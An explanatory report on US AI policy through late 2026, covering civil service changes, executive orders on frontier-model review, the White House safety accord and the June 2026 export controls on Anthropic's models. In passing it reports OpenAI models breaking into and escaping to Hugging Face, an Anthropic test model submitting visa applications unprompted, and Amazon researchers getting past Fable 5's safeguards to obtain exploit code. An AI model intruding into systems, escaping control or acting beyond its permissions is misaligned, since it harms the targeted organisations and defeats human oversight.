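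People who challenge these moves in court also face a procedural obstacle. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can strike down an agency's decision if the agency has not explained it properly, but the president is not an "agency" under that law. OPM's final rule left the decision to move positions to the president, and the Congressional Research Service noted that this may keep judges from reviewing those decisions in the usual way.

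As of mid-November 2026, no court had ruled on whether the new category is lawful. The Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, and an association of federal retirees are suing before Judge Paul Friedman in Washington. They argue that Congress wrote the exception for political appointees only (Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint*, 2026). In August the government asked Friedman to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. In October the plaintiffs submitted statements from seven affected members and asked to keep their names secret, a request the government opposed (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*). AFGE and other groups combined their lawsuits in Maryland in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026).

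### Which AI jobs are on the list

The appendix to the White House order lists only four NIST job descriptions, all for policy advisers or their supervisors. Several people can share one description, and it is unclear from the titles whether any of them work at CAISI. The appendix lists no engineers, computer scientists or other technical staff under NIST.

The list has more than two dozen job descriptions from the Bureau of Industry and Security, including those for export policy analysts, their supervisors and the bureau's director of technology. The difference between the agencies fits the government's stated purpose, since these officials, unlike NIST's testers, help decide which companies need a license. The administration has therefore loosened job protections most where career staff have real power over AI companies. An analyst who thought a license requirement unfairly singled out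 one firm would now take a greater risk by objecting.

NIST's technical staff could still be added later. Under the 2020 criteria, which still guide agencies, working with unpublished policy proposals can be enough to qualify a position, and many people who write AI standards do that.

### NIST's losses and the risk framework

NIST had about 3,400 federal employees when Trump returned to office. It fired roughly 70 probationary employees in March 2025, far fewer than the 500 or so that early press reports had predicted. By early 2026 it had lost around 700 people, or about a fifth of its staff. Firings explain only a small part of this decline, while resignations, retirements and a hiring freeze explain more. McKenzie cites an estimate that federal science agencies as a whole lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026.

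A lack of funding is a less convincing explanation for NIST's staff losses. The White House proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by about $325 million, or more than a quarter, but Congress instead gave it more than it had received the year before. NIST lost the staff anyway. Congress cannot easily persuade experts to stay or make an administration fill the posts it funds.

The clearest loss for AI standards work is of experienced staff. Elham Tabassi, who led the writing of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, left in 2025 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. NIST has continued to publish drafts on AI security and testing, but it is hard to tell how much sooner they would have appeared, or how much better they would have been, with a full staff.

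The White House has had a more visible effect on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published the framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. It divides the work of managing risks into four functions: assigning responsibility for them (govern), identifying them (map), testing for them (measure) and acting on them (manage). Many companies use it, and some state laws give firms that follow it a degree of legal protection.

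In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The most obvious target in the main text is a passage on workforce diversity. A 2024 companion guide to generative AI would lose more, because its list of twelve risks includes environmental damage and threats to the integrity of information. The instruction does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems, so the revision may change little for the dangers that most concern frontier developers.

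The way the White House gave the instruction is more worrying than its content. NIST had written the framework over about 18 months with comments from companies, researchers and advocacy groups, which was partly why users trusted it. The White House decided on the deletions before NIST had asked anyone whether they were sensible. A later president could order the passages restored just as easily, and companies that build their procedures around the framework would have to follow each change or ignore the framework. But in the law that required the framework, Congress listed fairness and bias among the subjects NIST must address, so NIST cannot lawfully drop them just because a president asks.

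### Outside advisers

Members of advisory bodies mostly have other jobs as executives, professors or advocates. They have no civil service rights, and whoever appoints them can usually dismiss them without giving a reason. Four bodies have mattered most for AI.

| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints the members | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee | A statute, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | The commerce secretary | Not abolished; appears to have been idle since early 2025 |
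| AI Safety and Security Board | Biden's 2023 AI order and the homeland security secretary's general power to set up committees | The homeland security secretary | Dissolved |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | A 2021 executive order and the same general power | Homeland security officials | All members dismissed; no new ones appear to have been named |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | An executive order of January 2025 | The president | Refilled in March 2026 |

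The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office. Its acting secretary said this would prevent the misuse of resources and keep the department focused on national security. Those dismissed included the members of the AI Safety and Security Board, which had advised on AI in power grids, hospitals and other critical services. The board included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with academics and civil rights leaders. Trump also revoked Biden's AI order that day, which removed much of the board's legal basis.

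The Cyber Safety Review Board is probably the greater loss. It investigated major computer break-ins and published its findings, and in 2024 it blamed Microsoft's poor security for a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. When its members were dismissed, they were examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. Such a board would have been well suited to review the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The FTC can investigate whether OpenAI broke the law, but its job is not to explain to other developers how the escape happened.

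Trump's science council had no outside members for its first 14 months. The first 13 he named were mostly technology executives and investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Biden's AI board also had many executives, but Trump's council has few independent researchers who could challenge the executives on a technical point. This may matter for the report on AI risks that the council has since been asked to write.

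The National AI Advisory Committee was established by statute, but that has not protected it much. The commerce secretary cannot abolish it but can leave its seats empty or ignore its advice. The science council exists only by executive order, and it is active because the president wants to use it.

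## How long do AI safety policies based on executive orders last?

An executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it to. Biden's AI order of October 2023 lasted 448 days, until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The policies that replaced it are all still in place, but they require much less of AI companies, and the presidency has not changed hands since they were adopted.

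An executive order binds federal agencies, but it binds companies only if it relies on a power that Congress has given the president. Biden's order relied on such a power, but Trump's 2026 order on frontier models does not, so companies can choose whether to take part.

### Company promises and Biden's order

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would protect the files that make up a trained model from theft and share information about risks with the government and each other. They also promised to have outside experts test new models before release, but only models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect, which has not happened at the federal level. They would face no penalty if they broke them.

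Biden made part of this a legal duty with Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and collect information about it. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring developers of very large models to report their training plans, the security of their model files and the results of their safety tests.

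The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common estimate of a language model's training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so its developer would have to report. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need only about a third of the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which at full speed could train a model of reportable size in under 12 days.

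A developer could calculate all this before training began, so there was little to argue about. But computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, since better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. The order allowed for this by requiring Commerce to update the thresholds regularly.

Anyone who willfully refused to report risked a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine was trivial for these companies, but their executives had reason to take the prison term seriously. Companies only had to report, so they could disclose an alarming test result and release the model anyway. Critics argued that Congress had never meant the Defense Production Act for this purpose, and no court settled the question while the order was in force.

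### Revocation and replacement

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. The new order told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to undo whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI. It also called for an action plan within 180 days, which became the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The order placed no duties on companies and is still in force. Trump's later order against state AI laws, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet from June 2026, called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

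The reporting duty ended easily because Commerce had not finished turning it into a regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but Biden left office before it was final. A final rule would have stayed in effect after the order ended, and a later administration could have enforced it even if Trump's appointees had ignored it.

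### The order that Trump almost didn't sign

By spring 2026 some of Trump's own officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wanted the government to see powerful models before release, partly because of Anthropic's Mythos. On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their flights.

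*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the best account of what happened. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, later joined Anthropic, which had a stake in the order. The paper reports that David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, called the president that morning and, in one official's words, "derailed it". Sacks reportedly told him that people in the AI industry worried a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and help China catch up. Trump said publicly that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead. These explanations are compatible, but the account of the call relies on unnamed officials.

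Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after the canceled ceremony. The most obvious change was that the government would get up to 30 days of early access to a model instead of 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The clause denying any licensing power was unchanged from the May draft.

The case for the shorter period was practical as well as political. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. CAISI, with its small budget, would have struggled to give six models proper attention. But shorter reviews also leave less time to find problems in each model.

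### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 deals with frontier models, while most of the rest of the order concerns the government's own computer systems. The section gave officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the review. They had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but Commerce had no leading role.

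Subsection (a) provides for a classified benchmark that tests a model's hacking ability. Officials decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models reach it. The national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others advise the NSA director but have no veto. Since the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a biological virus would not qualify.

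Because the tests are secret, a developer can't work out in advance whether a model will be covered, which it could do under Biden's threshold. Officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the officials decide whether to share them.

Under subsection (b), a developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners, not to the public, so the public release could come much more than 30 days after the government first sees the model. The partners are supposed to include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Early access could be worth a lot of money, and Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that officials could use the selection of partners to favor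 some firms over others.

Under subsection (c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for a new model. The clause does not prohibit licensing under other laws, so Frazier and Rozenshtein overstated its effect when they described the scheme as "explicitly barred from becoming a licensing regime". The order published by the White House also preserves the powers that other laws give to departments. Commerce used one of those powers later in June, when it put export controls on Anthropic.

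The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had wrongly designated its model, or wrongly left it out, could not sue under the order. A designation doesn't oblige the developer to do anything, but it affects who gets help. The order tells officials to make it easier for agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and others to use security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

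Biden and Trump both wanted the government to learn about powerful models before the public got them, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* argued that the logic of their orders was "structurally identical". But Biden's order required companies to give information to a civilian department, and used a public number to decide which models were covered. Trump's order invites companies to hand over the model itself, and decides which models are covered with a secret test that an intelligence agency controls. Officials could learn more about a model under Trump's order, because they can test it themselves, but only if its developer agrees.

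### How far officials have carried it out

The framework was due on August 1. On August 4, the White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others, and the companies agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration decided not to publish the framework and has not released the threshold or the list of trusted partners.

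Outsiders know about the framework mainly from leaks. Nolan reported that it covers closed models (ones whose files the developer keeps private) if they are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk, but that a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined those terms. Under the framework, developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company may have to limit its own employees' use of it. Limiting employees' use could be valuable because companies often use a new model internally for weeks before release, and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

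Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This makes little difference for most of the Chinese models that worry US officials, because their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA anyway. It matters more for American open-weight developers. They avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval.

Reviews were under way before the framework existed. The government worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given officials early access to a cybersecurity model, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that by October officials had used the voluntary process for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that the Commerce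 Department was managing it. Nolan had heard that a mixture of officials, rather than a single agency, would run the reviews. Both accounts could be right if Commerce coordinates the others. But the June order gave Commerce only a consulting role, so the practice seems to have moved away from the text within four months without anyone having to amend the order.

### Testing agreements with companies

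CAISI's agreements with developers have outlasted the order that led to the center's creation. In August 2024, under its old name, the center signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on testing and reducing risks. In 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with frontier developers, and CAISI renegotiated the existing ones.

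The agreements did not end when Trump revoked Biden's order, because they were between the center and the companies and did not depend on the order. The companies also had reasons to keep them, since they get tests from people with access to classified knowledge and can point to the results when someone proposes a stricter system. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw the May draft largely as an extension of these agreements with some coordination added.

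The agreements show that cooperation can continue under a new president, but its content may still change. CAISI, for instance, no longer publishes reports devoted to American models.

### The September order and accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order and a separate accord with AI executives. The "Super Intelligence" order governs the terms the federal government uses (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*) and has no direct effect on the safety of any model.

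The accord matters more, although it has no legal force. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and a company of Elon Musk's that different reports call xAI, X or SpaceX. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, covering cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
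- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

The company does nearly all the checking itself or pays for it. It hires the auditor, and the auditor reports to its board. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the document "morally binding". When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, which could treat a broken promise as deception.

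On December 3 the companies and the administration agreed on dates for these steps, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date.

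Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that a company could meet every deadline without anyone completing an audit, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, the auditors also arrive a month before the companies have to settle the standards to be checked. Each company writes its own standards, so six firms could pass six different audits. Nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Still, a company that has not hired an auditor by January will find it harder to claim compliance than it would have under the undated promises.

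### The task force and its reports

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Besides its four leaders, its members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's responsibilities should be, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

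The task force adopted its charter on October 15. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the 120 days run from that date. If so, they end on February 12, 2027. That leaves less than two weeks after the accord's January deadline to check which companies have kept their commitments.

At the same meeting, the force commissioned a separate risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". It is broader than the June order, which covers only testing for hacking. Two of the council's members, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, run companies that signed the accord.

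Emil Michael, one of the force's vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The force has no legal power to punish either, but Ferguson can open an FTC investigation and Michael has influence over Pentagon contracts. A company would therefore be unwise to treat their requests as optional, even though compliance is voluntary under the published rules.

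Clayton may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Stockbrokers have one that can fine and expel its members. It works because Congress requires most brokers to join and a federal agency supervises it. Without a similar statute, an AI organization could expel a company, but the company could keep operating as before.

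### The instruments compared

The day counts in this table run up to December 6, 2026. The last column covers only the direct consequences of ignoring each instrument and leaves out possible retaliation by officials through other means.

| Instrument | Days in force | Who can end it | What a company loses by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 company commitments | 1,234; nobody appears to have formally ended them | Each company, for itself | Reputation; possibly an FTC deception case |
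| Executive Order 14110 | 448, ended January 20, 2025 | The president | Up to $10,000, or a year in prison for the person responsible, for willfully not reporting |
| Executive Order 14179 | 682 | The president | Nothing; it is addressed to agencies |
| CAISI's 2024 testing agreements | 829, with new terms since 2026 | In practice, the company or the Commerce Department | The center's help and test results |
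| Executive Order 14409 | 187 | The president | A say in choosing trusted partners, and early notice of the government's concerns |
| "Super Intelligence" order | 68 | The president | Nothing |
| White House accord | 68 | Any signatory, for itself; the White House can also drop it | Reputation; possibly an FTC or investor lawsuit |
| Super Intelligence Force | 52 since its charter | The president | Nothing directly |

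The only policy instrument that carried a possible prison sentence is also the only one that a president has revoked. One case doesn't prove that stricter policies are more likely to be revoked, but there is less reason to remove a policy that requires little. This is partly why the 2023 commitments, which required very little of companies, have lasted longest, so how long a policy lasts is poor evidence that it works.

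The ages of Trump's orders aren't very informative either, because he is still in office. If he keeps Executive Order 14409 until the end of his term, it will be 963 days old when his successor can first revoke it. It could also change much sooner, as its near-cancellation in May suggests.

### Flexible policy or personal access?

Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the force, has given the clearest defense of the administration's approach. He told Curi that the worst thing the government could do was to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that would have unintended effects. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar point in September, saying that events had overtaken the House's earlier AI proposals. Biden's computing threshold gives this argument some support, because a number that could be used to identify exceptional models in 2023 was bound to become less reliable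 as training methods improved.

Voluntary policy can also move quickly. The White House got dates from six companies 65 days after they signed the accord, while Biden's Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule after almost 15 months. The comparison favors the accord, though, because hiring an auditor is much easier to agree on than a regulation that has to stand up in court.

Kupor and other officials also believe that audits and reports to boards will have serious consequences under securities law. If an auditor tells directors that a safeguard has failed and the company tells investors that it works, investors can sue. The risk of a lawsuit is a real incentive, especially for Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November. But it protects investors rather than others a model might harm, such as a hospital whose computers it attacks.

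The main criticism of this approach is that it makes policy "dependent on whomever the president happened to talk to last", as Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote. They thought the May draft's drawbacks were acceptable, and argued that canceling it would leave access to models to be decided in private, case-by-case deals. Rozenshtein later took a job at Anthropic, which is a reason to read the argument with some care, but the main facts about the canceled ceremony don't depend on either writer's opinions.

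Later events weaken their account in one respect. Sacks's call delayed the order by twelve days and probably helped shorten the access period, but it did not stop the order. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were pressing for more oversight, and the president listened to them too. More than 60 of Trump's political allies, including Steve Bannon, had asked for mandatory testing and didn't get it. Trump seems to have compromised between the two camps.

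The charge is stronger when it concerns people outside those camps. Forlini said smaller companies attended the August meeting, but Nolan's source said only a handful of firms were present for the discussion of the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". McGuire and Thierer disagree about how much to regulate, but neither can read the framework to check whether it treats companies equally.

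Kupor argues for rules that officials can change quickly, but this does not address the complaint, because such rules can still be public. Biden's order published its threshold and directed Commerce to keep revising it. The administration has a good reason to hide the questions on a hacking test, but it could publish the definition of a covered model, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the number of reviews completed. It could then change the definition and criteria whenever the technology required it.

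## How did an export order take two AI models offline in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter that barred it from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it turned off both models for everyone. Lutnick lifted the controls 18 days later, after the company added a safeguard and promised to work more closely with the government. He never published a standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, so other developers can't be sure how to avoid the same treatment.

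### How export controls usually work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a public list of controlled items. An exporter looks up its product and the destination, and applies for a license if the rules require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications along with Commerce. The review can be slow, but a company can usually work out in advance whether it needs a license, and its competitors have to follow the same rules.

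With an is-informed letter, the bureau skips most of these steps. It privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Secrecy makes sense in those cases because a public warning would give the buyer time to stock up. Commerce often follows the letters with public restrictions.

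Lutnick's letter also covered "deemed exports". The bureau's regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. If a firm shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Chinese engineer in its California office, the regulations count that as an export to China.

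### From launch to shutdown

The White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls about two weeks before the letter. Officials had learned that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. A source close to Anthropic said the organization was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing to be threatened.

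Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable was for the general public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations that use it to defend computer systems.

On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could get around the models' safeguards. An administration official said the government then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12.

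Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before sending either model to any foreign country or giving it to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times.

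Blocking users abroad would not have satisfied the order, because a French student in Boston is also a foreign person, and an internet address shows at most where someone is. Anthropic wrote that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Lutnick's later actions support this explanation. When he reopened Mythos 5 to selected American institutions, he expressly included their foreign employees, so nationality was evidently an obstacle even for customers the government trusted.

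Some outsiders thought Anthropic had shut down more than it needed to. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called the letter "so badly drafted" that it might not cover chatbot use, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noted that a total shutdown might also have served a political purpose. Both points are fair, but Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it read the order too narrowly, so it had good reason to be cautious that Friday night.

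### How serious was the danger?

The government feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models and that people would use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). One official told Axios that Anthropic had to keep the models locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses. Suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos 5 was also a factor, according to a person quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026).

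Each of these worries calls for a different remedy. Anthropic could fix a weak safeguard or cut off a suspicious customer, but it could do little about the government's defenses. The letter included no reasons, so the company had to work out from conversations which problem it was supposed to solve.

Amazon was concerned about the safeguards because its researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report and repeated the work with other models. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker ones. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. A Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that many experts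 who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's result was not very dangerous, but weaker evidence of what the next person to get past the safeguards might achieve. Anthropic itself described the model behind them as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so an official with a day to decide could reasonably worry about any failure of the safeguards. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm.

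Anthropic replied that no developer can prevent every bypass. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers inside and outside the government had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The flaw looks minor on the public evidence, though the government may have known of something worse that it did not disclose.

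The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had permission to release Fable. Anthropic told Axios that it had received explicit government approval. Administration officials said it had failed to "honor" Trump's June 2 executive order. Both claims are hard to assess because the order's review was voluntary and officials had not yet settled its terms. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the government a preview and worked with it on reducing risks. Someone in the government may well have told the company to go ahead, but Axios did not report who did or what they said. Even a clear approval would not have stopped officials from reconsidering when Amazon brought them new information.

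Accounts of the last hours before the letter also conflict. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". The source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Each side may be describing part of the same conversation, if Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable but was willing to fix it.

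### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He named them in an annex and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and it returned the next day.

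In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. It also announced more specific commitments to give the government early access to any model that is a real advance in areas relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

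Lutnick can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for deciding that either has happened and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, as the law firm Spencer Fane pointed out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The precise terms of the commitments are not public, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether Anthropic had broken them.

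The new safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic reported that it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI said this about the old safeguards, its view conflicts with the government's reason for imposing the controls, which was that it distrusted those safeguards.

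### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. One, a section of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the bureau send an is-informed letter if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for finding such a risk. But Lutnick applied the license requirement to people from every country, including close allies, and the firm knew of no precedent for that.

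It is less clear that a customer who uses a model receives an export. A company that sent a model's weights abroad, the billions of numbers set during training, would probably be exporting technology, since the recipient could run a copy of the model. Anthropic's customers never get the weights. They send a request to a server, usually in the United States, and get an answer back.

The bureau's past statements support the view that remote use is not an export. It advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In a 2016 rule it said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Members would have had less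 reason to pass it if they thought the bureau already had that power, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

The arguments on the government's side start from the purpose of the law. As Loveless puts the case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of capability they exist to control. This argument is persuasive as a reason for Congress to give Commerce the power, but less so as a reading of regulations that define an export more narrowly.

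Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested that some of the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as hacking tools. Rozenshtein, who later joined Anthropic, called the legal authority "plausible" overall but doubted that it covered every use of the models. Harvard Law Review objected that Lutnick had restricted the models themselves without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

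Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreign firms can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access is a bit like giving them the technology. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers do this, so it could not easily dismiss the argument. But the regulations treat a similar problem differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

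The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights and weakest for ordinary customers, who were almost everyone affected. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. No judge appears to have ruled on whether Commerce exceeded its powers.

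### Who reviewed the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other department had to approve the letter. He said the usual reviews by State, Defense and Energy apply to license applications, and is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same process (S&P Global (2026)). Commerce alone can therefore impose a worldwide restriction on a product used by millions of people, even though an application to ship one batch of equipment may need review by four departments.

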